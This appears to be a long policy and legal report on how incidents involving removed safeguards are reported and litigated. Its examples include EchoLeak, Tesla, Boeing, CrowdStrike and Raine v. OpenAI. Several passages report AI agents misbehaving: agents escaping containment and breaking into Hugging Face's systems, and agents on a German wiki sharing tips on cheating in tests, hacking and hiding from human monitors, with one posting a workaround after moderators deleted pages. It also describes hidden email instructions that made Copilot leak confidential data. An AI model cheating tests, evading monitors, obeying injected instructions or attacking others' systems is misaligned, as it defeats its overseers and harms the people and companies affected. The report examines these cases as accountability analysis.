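A report under SB 53 would give the same results as the OECD framework, if the incident qualified at all. NHTSA's order does not apply because no vehicle was involved.

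The code performs well here partly because it was written with AI models in mind. A developer must report the inputs that contributed to a harmful output, and an agent's instructions are an input. But the code has no rule for how far back the chain of events should go, so a report could begin on 8 July, when the agents reached the internet again, and omit the restart the day before.

It is also unclear whether the code covers the whole incident, because an unreleased model carried out most of the attack. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page reproduces an explanatory passage of the Act that supports a broad reading, because it applies the reporting duty when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident.

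The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1604*. The entry's summary covers only the agents' escape, the break-in and the containment of the break-in. The editor's timeline begins in early July and includes details such as the nearly one million shortened links the agents created, but it omits the signs in May, the alert in June and the restart.

A reader could still find some of these decisions by following the entry's links to 12 reports, which include OpenAI's own responses and the New York Times article about staff warnings that executives did not act on. But a researcher who used only the summaries to count how often developers had dropped a safeguard would miss this incident.

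The OECD's monitor shows another way to record such decisions. Its entry *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* describes OpenAI's decision to dissolve its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks. The entry classifies the decision itself as a "hazard" because less oversight could plausibly lead to harm. It mentions the Hugging Face breach only as background.

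This approach could help record removed checks that led to no accident, because an event can be entered before any harm occurs. But the monitor finds events through the news, and few companies announce that they have switched off a check. The reasoning in this entry is also AI-generated, and it assumes that reassigning the team's duties reduced oversight.

### The German wiki that agents used as a message board

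Some incidents reach a public database only after an outsider discovers them. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes one that came to light in September 2026. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site about programming, to exchange tips on cheating in the company's tests.

Independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. Some were about hacking and hiding from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses connected with OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had found out and shut the agents down.

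OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but did not say when it had learned of the incident. It said the incident was similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases.

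No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, according to Nolan. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover such events. SB 53's category for models that deceive their developers comes closest to covering this one, since some agents shared ways to hide from monitors, but it also requires evidence of increased catastrophic risk. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

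The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki. It would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported promptly or only once journalists were asking questions. They also cannot tell whether the report covers why the agents had access to the wiki, or who decided not to tell its moderators. The European reporting duty probably produced a record that US law would not have, but the public cannot use it to trace the decisions.

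OpenAI said it was developing its own framework for reporting misbehaviour during training, testing and use, and planned to publish it within weeks. Such a framework could cover many events that fall outside SB 53 because they injure nobody. But OpenAI would choose what to report and could change the rules. Johnston argued that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that lawmakers should expand the existing laws instead.

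### A framework for incidents with AI agents

A better form would need a better list of possible causes. Ezell and colleagues proposed one for AI agents in August 2025, with three groups of factors:

| Group | What it covers | Example from the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, standing instructions, and the software around the model | Short instructions, no classifiers |
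| Contextual factors | The task, the agent's tools and the information available to it | Tasks that no model had solved, weaknesses in the network |
| Cognitive errors | Faults in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Choosing to attack another company's systems |

System and contextual factors make a cognitive error more likely, and the error leads directly to the incident. In the terms used for other accidents, the cognitive error is the active failure, and many of the system factors are latent conditions. The term "cognitive" describes a category of faults in an agent's visible behaviour and does not imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

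The framework covers design choices, but not the management decisions behind them. An investigator could use it to establish that the software around the model lacked a filter, but its detailed list of causes has no entry for removing the filter to meet a launch date, ignoring a warning or restarting a test too soon. The omission is surprising because the paper cites an aviation method that does have such entries, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. That system sorts causes into unsafe acts, the conditions that preceded them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. The last two categories would cover OpenAI's restart and Uber's removal of the second operator.

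Ezell and colleagues do not claim their list is complete, and they want investigators to be free to add factors. Their advice on records may be more useful for tracing decisions than the list. They recommend that developers keep a change log for each version of a model, covering its training and the software around it. An investigator could use such a log to find the date a filter was removed, and then ask who was responsible.

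Records of an agent's activity are less useful for this purpose because companies often keep them only briefly. Anthropic, for example, stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default when the paper appeared, and for up to two years after a violation of its usage policies. Knight Capital's loss began with a decision made nine years earlier. To trace a history that long, investigators need change logs and meeting minutes that are kept longer than activity records.

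The paper also applies the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information showed that Copilot had not filtered out the instructions, but not how its defences worked. To judge Microsoft's fix, investigators would need the change logs for those defences from before and after it. They could also use the logs to check whether Copilot had ever had a stronger filter.

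### The case for short forms

There are good reasons not to turn every incident report into an investigation. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, its 2026 justification for collecting crash reports, estimates that companies will submit 9,574 reports a year and spend about two hours on each. The reports are meant to help the agency decide which crashes to look into further, and for that it needs many comparable reports more than a few thorough ones.

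If companies had to spend 40 hours searching the design history behind each of the 9,129 crashes that NHTSA expects them to report, they would spend about 365,000 hours a year, 19 times the current total. Some would probably respond with standard paragraphs written by lawyers. If NHTSA instead chose 1% of the crashes and companies spent 200 hours on each, the extra work would be about 18,000 hours, and the agency could tailor its questions to each crash.

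Short deadlines can also make reports less accurate. Before 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA extended the deadline to five days after companies complained that it forced them to keep staff available at weekends and made errors more likely. The agency often did not follow up for several days anyway, and companies usually contacted it directly about the most notable crashes. NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, because the duplicates had caused confusion. In 2026 it considered 14 public comments and kept the order unchanged.

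Requiring companies to answer a question about causes within five days could even do harm, because by then they would often know only the active failure, such as a driver who looked away. NHTSA expects updates to only 4% of the five-day reports on self-driving vehicles, so a hasty first answer might never be corrected. OpenAI needed several days to explain even the outline of what had gone wrong with GPT-4o.

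For these reasons, asking for short reports and then investigating selected incidents seems better than asking everyone to fill in a long form. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, proposes a similar system, with compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from people with relevant knowledge, and reports from the public. An independent agency would investigate the root causes of significant incidents. CSET found that reliance on voluntary reports in healthcare had left incidents out and produced data that researchers could not compare.

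Wei and Heim explain why one system may struggle to do all this. Regulators may want reports to help everyone learn from mistakes or to penalise whoever is responsible, but people are less willing to report voluntarily if they expect a fine. In their study of nine safety-critical industries, systems that pursued both aims were rare. US aviation has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. A similar channel for AI developers' staff might collect evidence that a company's report leaves out. At OpenAI, two employees had identified the weak monitoring months before the attack.

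Incident forms could stay short and still ask whether anyone had removed, disabled or weakened a safeguard on the system and, if so, when and with whose approval. A company could usually answer without deciding what caused the incident. If answering took five minutes on average, the question would add about 760 hours a year, or 4%, to the time spent on reporting under NHTSA's scheme.

Uber would have had to answer yes, but Tesla could have answered no for many Autopilot crashes because the missing protections had never existed. The question would need to specify a baseline, such as the last version in public use, or companies could disagree about what counted as a removal. It would also miss removals that did not lead to a crash.

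## When is a company liable for removing a safeguard?

A person hurt by an automated system usually has to sue for compensation, and few laws specifically forbid a company from removing a safeguard. The market access rule that Knight Capital broke is unusual because it lists the controls that brokers must have. Where no such rule applies, a claimant has to challenge the removal through a more general legal claim. The main ones in the United States are negligence and design defect.

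### The four elements of negligence

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. To win a negligence claim against the operator of the imaginary swimming pool, the injured swimmers would have to prove four elements:

| Element | What the swimmers would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Duty | The operator owed them reasonable care |
| Breach | A reasonable operator would not have left the sensor comparison switched off |
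| Causation | With the comparison on, they would probably have escaped injury |
| Harm | They suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates |

A pool plainly owes a duty to its customers, but duty is harder to establish when someone other than the company inflicts the harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

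The last element matters for trading and benefit systems. Courts readily allow negligence claims for injuries and damaged property, but they are reluctant to allow them for purely financial losses, which they mostly leave to contract law.

### Weighing the cost of a check

Disputes over a removed safeguard are often about breach, meaning whether the company failed to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

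Suppose a check costs $200,000 a year and would prevent an accident that costs $50 million:

| Yearly chance of the accident | Expected harm per year | Cost of the check | Is dropping it negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| 0.2% | $100,000 | $200,000 | No |

The answer changes at a probability of 0.4%, and a company would struggle to tell from its own record whether its risk was above or below that. It has about a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident if the yearly risk is 1%, and about a 98% chance if the risk is 0.2%. Ten years without an accident is therefore weak evidence that the check was unnecessary.

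The figures in the table also depend on the check always working. If it stopped only 30% of the accidents, it would save $150,000 a year at the higher risk, and removing it would no longer be negligent. It would have to stop at least 40% to be worth its cost. A claimant therefore needs evidence of the check's effectiveness to prove both breach and causation.

Companies often defend a removal by arguing that the check created another risk, as Uber did with false alarms. Hand's formula can count that risk as part of the check's burden. If false alarms from the $200,000 check cause another $150,000 of harm a year, the burden is $350,000, still less than the $500,000 of harm it prevents. But the company also has to consider less drastic changes than removal. Uber could have kept its protection against false alarms and still let the car brake hard once a collision was unavoidable.

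The burden of keeping a check that already exists (B) may be fairly small, because the company has already paid to develop it and would save only the running costs by removing it. But if the check delays a profitable launch, the largest cost may be lost sales, and a court has to decide how much weight to give those lost sales against the risk of injury.

Judges seldom give juries the formula. They usually ask jurors what a reasonably careful person or company would have done. Jurors answer knowing that the accident happened, so hindsight bias can easily affect their judgment. A risk that engineers had reason to estimate at 0.2% may look much larger in court.

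### Causation when several checks failed

In a civil case, a claimant generally has to show that the missing check would more likely than not have prevented the harm. In the earlier example of three layers, the missing check would have caught 90% of the faults that got past the other two, or about 45% if all three shared a weakness. With no other evidence, a claimant would succeed at 90% but fail at 45%.

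A company can still be liable for removing a safeguard when something else also went wrong. At the pool, either the sensor comparison or the attendant's hand test might have protected the swimmers, so the lack of either one could be a necessary cause of their injuries.

The test works badly when two missing checks depended on each other. Suppose one company removed an alarm and another had already dismissed the guard who would have answered it. Restoring either safeguard alone would not have prevented the accident, so each company can blame the other. Courts disagree about such cases, and some hold a company liable if its omission would have been enough to cause the harm by itself. The claimant has a stronger case if one company removed both safeguards, because a court can then consider the two decisions together.

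### Why an earlier version helps to prove a design defect

A design defect is a flaw in a product's design, as opposed to a fault in making one unit. In many states, a company that makes a defective product is liable even if the company was careful, a rule called strict liability. The two main tests courts use for a design defect are whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect and whether the design's risks outweighed its benefits.

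Many US courts also require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer, feasible version that the company could have sold. Florida does not require this. In California, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A specific alternative still makes a claim there more persuasive.

An earlier version that had the missing safeguard is a good candidate for the safer design a claimant points to. The maker of the metal press can hardly call a gate impossible if it used to sell presses with one, and its records should show what the gate cost and how much it slowed the work. A claimant who relies on an imagined device needs an expert to design it, and the company can object that nobody has ever made it work.

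The company can still argue that the old product was less useful, or that its safeguard would not have suited the new product. Atomic Energy of Canada could not have argued convincingly that independent beam monitors were impracticable, because the Therac-20 had them. Boeing would have a stronger argument that the safeguards in its tanker's flight-control software did not suit an airliner, since the two aircraft do different jobs.

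The rules of evidence also let a claimant use an earlier version of a product more freely than a later repair. US federal courts generally do not let a claimant use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect, because that could discourage repairs. After the Tempe crash, Uber arranged for Volvo's braking to run alongside its own system. A claimant could use that change to show that the arrangement was feasible, if Uber disputed it, but not that Uber had been negligent. The exclusion does not cover changes the company made before the accident, so it does not keep out evidence that the company removed a check.

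These rules were developed for physical goods, and US courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed to the extent that they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed.

### How knowledge leads to punitive damages

Punitive damages are money awarded beyond compensation to punish conscious disregard of a danger. States set different thresholds for awarding them, and many require "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not". A company that misjudged a risk may have to compensate the victim but not pay punitive damages.

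In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. There was evidence that managers knew from crash tests that the tank was vulnerable and decided against inexpensive fixes.

A removed check can help prove this kind of knowledge, because somebody once installed it to guard against the danger. But the people who removed it may not have known what it was for, or may have disabled it by accident, as Knight did. A warning that reached the decision-makers, along with a record of what they did about it, is better evidence.

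### Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* applied these rules to a driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S at about 62 mph when he bent down to look for his phone, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Electrek reports that Autopilot was engaged and that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light before hitting a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

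The law firm WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, written from the defence side, describes the claimants' argument that Autopilot fell short of what consumers expected and that Tesla had feasible alternatives, such as stricter limits on where drivers could use Autopilot. This argument did not depend on showing that Tesla had removed a check.

Tesla replied that Autopilot was never a substitute for an attentive driver. It also said that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. This makes the counterfactual test harder, because a car that only kept Autopilot's speed control working might still have crashed. The claimants' alternative, making Autopilot unavailable on that road, would have acted earlier, because McGee might not have felt able to look away from the road without it.

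In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Its award worked out as follows:

| | Benavides's family | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | Shared | Shared | $200 million |

McGee's fault reduced the compensation Tesla owed by two-thirds but did not defeat the claim. He was not one of the claimants and had already settled with them. Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share, whereas some other states let victims collect the full amount from any one wrongdoer.

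The punitive award is more than four-fifths of the total of about $243 million. The claimants wanted to present evidence of many earlier crashes, which can show that a company knew of a danger. WSHB reports that the court excluded most of them as unfairly prejudicial and admitted a few that closely resembled this one. There had also been official warnings. After the fatal 2016 crash in Williston, the NTSB had recommended better monitoring of drivers.

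Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026. She ruled that the evidence "more than supported" the jury's findings and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Electrek. Tesla appealed, and the case is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Business and legal groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) emphasises that the jury held the driver primarily responsible, and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The driver's larger share of responsibility is a weak argument by itself, because punitive damages depend on how culpable Tesla's own conduct was. A company with a minority share of responsibility for a crash can still have knowingly ignored a danger.

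In *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies argue that the verdict would create a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. NHTSA later found Tesla's driver monitoring weaker than its rivals', but that does not establish what was standard when Tesla sold the car in this case. The Chamber's objection is more relevant to missing safeguards, because a company that had removed its own working safeguard would find it much harder to use.

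Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensation. The $200 million in punitive damages is about 1.6 times the full compensation but 4.7 times Tesla's share of it, so the award could differ by tens of millions of dollars depending on which figure a court uses.

A similar case against Tesla had a different result. According to EVMagz, a Florida appeals court ruled in February 2025 that a jury could not consider punitive damages over the death of Jeremy Banner, who was using Autopilot when his Model 3 crashed in 2019. The NTSB had criticised Tesla's design after the crash, so a safety board's criticism evidently does not guarantee that a court will find conscious disregard.

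### Raine v. OpenAI

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the claimants do allege that a company removed a safeguard it once had. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that the chatbot gave him information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family see what he was planning. They blame three decisions by OpenAI:

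1. In spring 2024 it moved the launch of the GPT-4o model forward to 13 May, a day before a Google event, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. The Raines say that the chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time.
2. On 8 May 2024 it dropped a rule that ChatGPT must refuse to discuss suicide and self-harm.
3. On 12 February 2025 it loosened its rules again by taking self-harm off a list of disallowed content.

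The complaint relies partly on press reports for the first allegation. Outsiders can check the other two because they concern OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The table compares the 2022 guidelines, as the Raines quote them, with the 2024 and 2025 versions of the *Model Spec*.

| Situation | 2022 guidelines | May 2024 | February 2025 |
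|---|---|---|---|
| Content that encourages self-harm | Refuse | "Must not encourage or enable self-harm" | The same words |
| A request for methods | Refuse, as the Raines read it | Refuse and point to help | Refuse and point to a crisis line |
| A user in distress | No instruction quoted | Listen and offer crisis resources; "should not change or quit the conversation" | Much the same; "should never change or quit the conversation" |

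The published texts give little support to the claim that OpenAI loosened the self-harm rule a second time. In February 2025 OpenAI moved the rule to a section on taking extra care in risky situations, but kept its wording and still did not let users or developers override it. OpenAI also added that the model should always advise someone in imminent danger to seek immediate help. The May 2024 version has no list called "disallowed content" from which OpenAI could have removed the topic. The Raines also give conflicting dates for when the refusal rule disappeared, May 2024 in one paragraph and February 2025 in another.

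One February change fits their case better. In a section on illicit behaviour, OpenAI told the model never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The 2024 version had encouraged clarifying questions when a request was ambiguous. It is unclear whether the new instruction affected conversations about suicide, which had their own rules.

The May 2024 change may have been larger, depending on what the old rule meant. The 2022 guidelines called for refusing content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The Raines interpret this as a ban on any discussion of suicide. But a person who tells a chatbot that they feel hopeless is not obviously asking for such content, so the old rule may never have required the model to end that conversation.

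A change in OpenAI's Model Spec does not prove that the product changed. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that it had not yet used the document in its current form, and in February 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect it. To connect either revision to Raine's conversations, his parents would need training records or tests that compare the model before and after that revision.

OpenAI could argue that the instruction to stay in a conversation reduced a different risk, that a person in crisis would take a refusal as rejection. Its 2024 examples of bad answers include one in which the model says it is uncomfortable and changes the subject. Experts might disagree about how well staying in the conversation works. The Raines cite clinicians who recommended in September 2025 that ChatGPT tell suicidal users it is not human and direct them to a person or a crisis line.

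But this argument cannot excuse the most serious conduct that the Raines allege. Neither version of the Model Spec allowed ChatGPT to provide suicide methods. If ChatGPT did provide them, it broke OpenAI's rule, and the allegation about testing matters more than the revisions to the Model Spec.

OpenAI's later results are the strongest evidence for the testing claim. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, GPT-4o scored 100% on single-question tests about self-harm instructions, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in conversations with several turns. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. A longer testing period before launch might have revealed this, but only if OpenAI had used it to test long conversations.

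OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes a less hurried launch. It reports that more than 100 outside testers worked on versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, so testing began two months before the launch and continued after it. The final evaluation could still have been rushed, because a company can give outside testers months and leave its own staff only a week for the last checks.

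In November 2025 OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's consent. Earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to show what would have happened without the product, but they do not rule out causation, because a product can make an existing danger worse. The argument about terms of use is weaker if OpenAI could foresee that teenagers would ignore them.

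The case is still at an early stage. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated it with other claims against OpenAI, twelve in all, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the claimants' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). These procedural steps do not indicate who is likely to win.

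### Delta v. CrowdStrike

*Delta v. CrowdStrike* shows how a contract can limit liability for a missing test. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days and put its losses at more than $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in Georgia, alleging that the company had skipped proper testing and sent the update to all its customers at once.

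CrowdStrike said that a bug had caused an automated checker to approve the update, and that earlier updates of the same kind had worked. The company already released new versions of its main software in stages, so that a fault would reach few customers at first, but it did not do this for smaller, more frequent updates like the one that failed. It introduced staged releases for these updates after the outage.

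Causation is simpler in Delta's case against CrowdStrike than in *Raine*. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed computers almost as soon as they loaded it, so a test on an ordinary Windows machine would very probably have exposed the fault. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, and part of a fraud claim. She cited Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent.

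The harder dispute may be over the size of the damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer said that even if Delta won, Georgia law would limit the damages to single-digit millions of dollars. Even $9 million would be less than 2% of the loss Delta claims. Georgia courts generally do not let a company use a contract to limit its liability for gross negligence, which helps explain why Delta alleges more than ordinary carelessness.

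CrowdStrike also blames Delta for part of the loss, because other airlines recovered faster. This argument is about how much of the five days of disruption CrowdStrike should pay for, and it can hold even if CrowdStrike caused the outage.

A contract protects a company less against people who never agreed to it. Delta is a large company that could negotiate terms and insure itself, whereas Benavides and Angulo were standing by a road and had no agreement with Tesla about Autopilot.

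### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

State governments can sue without waiting for an injured customer. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. The suits mainly allege that the company misled consumers about the safety of its products, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

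As part of that case, the states allege that OpenAI has moved quickly from one model to the next without enough safety testing, despite warnings from whistleblowers and others inside the company. They also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Iowa's claim relates most closely to the decisions OpenAI made before that attack.

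The Raines have to connect OpenAI's testing with their son's death. A state bringing a consumer protection claim can usually focus on whether OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading. A gap between the testing a company described and the testing it did is evidence of that. But a company that promised less might be harder to sue this way, even if its product was just as dangerous.

The eight states suing OpenAI want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring stronger protections, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls and other protections suited to users' ages, and that it would keep working with experts and the states. Florida had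 filed a similar lawsuit in June.

### What changes under the EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes it easier to sue over the removal of a software safeguard. It replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A maker can be liable even if it wasn't careless. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but can get help with the evidence.

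Suppose the maker of an internet-connected heater sends out an update that removes a temperature limit, and a house burns down. The owner knows about the fire but not about the update. The directive provides four kinds of help:

| What the owner shows | What the court can or must do |
|---|---|
| Enough facts to make the claim plausible | Order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the heater's change log |
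| The maker failed to disclose it, the heater broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or it obviously malfunctioned in normal use | Presume that the heater was defective |
| The heater was defective, and fires are a typical result of that defect | Presume that the defect caused the fire |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity, but a defect or causal link is likely | Presume the defect, the causal link or both |

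The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. A court may also order disclosure only of what is necessary and proportionate, and it has to consider trade secrets. But a company that withholds its change log takes a considerable risk, because the court will then presume that the product was defective, which the log might have disproved.

Under the old rules, a maker could defend itself by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it first sold the product. That defence no longer works if the defect comes from a software update under the maker's control, including one that removes a safeguard. An earlier, safer version does not by itself prove a defect, because a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The owner would have to argue that, without the temperature limit, the heater was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

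Under the directive, a court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but not because a third party contributed to the damage. On facts like those in *Benavides*, a maker liable under the directive would owe the victims full compensation and would have to recover any contribution from the driver afterwards. The maker cannot use contract terms to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person.

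However, the directive covers only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Delta could not use it to recover the cost of cancelled flights, and someone given a false benefit debt could not use it to recover the money. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand can likewise be liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

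If a company breaks the EU's AI Act, courts might in some cases presume that its product was defective, because the Act contains mandatory safety requirements. This will help few claimants until the delayed rules for high-risk systems take effect.

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new rules may take effect at different times in different countries, because a directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties. If a country is late, a claimant there generally has to rely on existing national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

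A second proposal, the 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove that someone was at fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The directive could also have covered losses outside the product rules, such as those from discrimination. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. For losses outside the product rules, a claimant who suspects that a company removed a safeguard still depends on national rules about fault and evidence.

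## Which individuals and public bodies have been held responsible?

Rafaela Vasquez, who was operating Uber's test car, was the only person charged over Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe. She faced a charge of negligent homicide, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reports that her lawyer asked for a lighter sentence because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, which made a crash "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

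Uber faced no criminal charges. The local county attorney's office had worked with the company before, so it asked another county to decide whether to prosecute. Polk (2019), that county's attorney, wrote in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. She did recommend an expert analysis of the crash video to establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Her decision came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Meyer (2019), so there was no civil trial over its decisions either.

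### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, and the reading the operators relied on instead was misleading. Elish distinguishes a moral crumple zone from simple scapegoating because nobody has to plan it. It can result from a design that gives a machine most of the control but leaves a person formally in charge.

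The Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's definition. Within days, the police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator, Vasquez, might face charges. But Vasquez had more control than the definition implies, since the NTSB calculated that an attentive operator could have prevented the crash. Prosecutors had good grounds to blame her for her part in it. The people who had made her attention the main defence faced no comparable consequence.

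Elish offers the Therac-25 as a counterexample to the pattern of blaming the operator. The press blamed the computer, partly because the overdoses became public only after months of inquiry had implicated the manufacturer. The operators also had little way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury heard evidence about Autopilot's design and divided the blame between the driver and the company. Both cases suggest that operators are less likely to take all the blame when the people judging them already know how the machine works.

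Robodebt had no operator to blame. The people closest to the system were the benefit recipients, and officials treated them as debtors until they proved otherwise.

### The acquittal of Boeing's technical pilot

Mark Forkner was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges over the 737 MAX. As chief technical pilot, he had asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the flight manual. Prosecutors accused him of misleading the agency about the training that pilots would need. They said this saved Boeing tens of millions of dollars in penalties it would have owed to airlines (Koenig, 2022, *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*). A Texas jury acquitted him of all four counts of wire fraud on 23 March 2022.

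Wire fraud requires an intent to deceive, and the House committee had been unable to establish whether Forkner knew about the more powerful version of MCAS when he made his request. One juror thought the case showed a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to *Flying*.

Convicting Forkner would not have held anyone responsible for the decision to rely on a single sensor. AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* notes that he was not an engineer. He worked on simulators, training and manuals. The Justice Department said in 2021 that senior management did not facilitate the misconduct, and Reuters (2022) repeated this after the verdict. But that statement concerned deceiving the FAA and did not clear anyone of responsibility for the design.

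### The criminal case against Boeing

The case against Boeing also concerned deception. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. On the same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a charge while the company meets certain conditions. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement.

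In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve the deal, according to Fortune (2025). In May 2025 the department made a third deal, agreeing to drop the charge if Boeing paid $1.1 billion and took remedial measures. Prosecutors argued that Boeing might escape any further punishment if the case went to trial.

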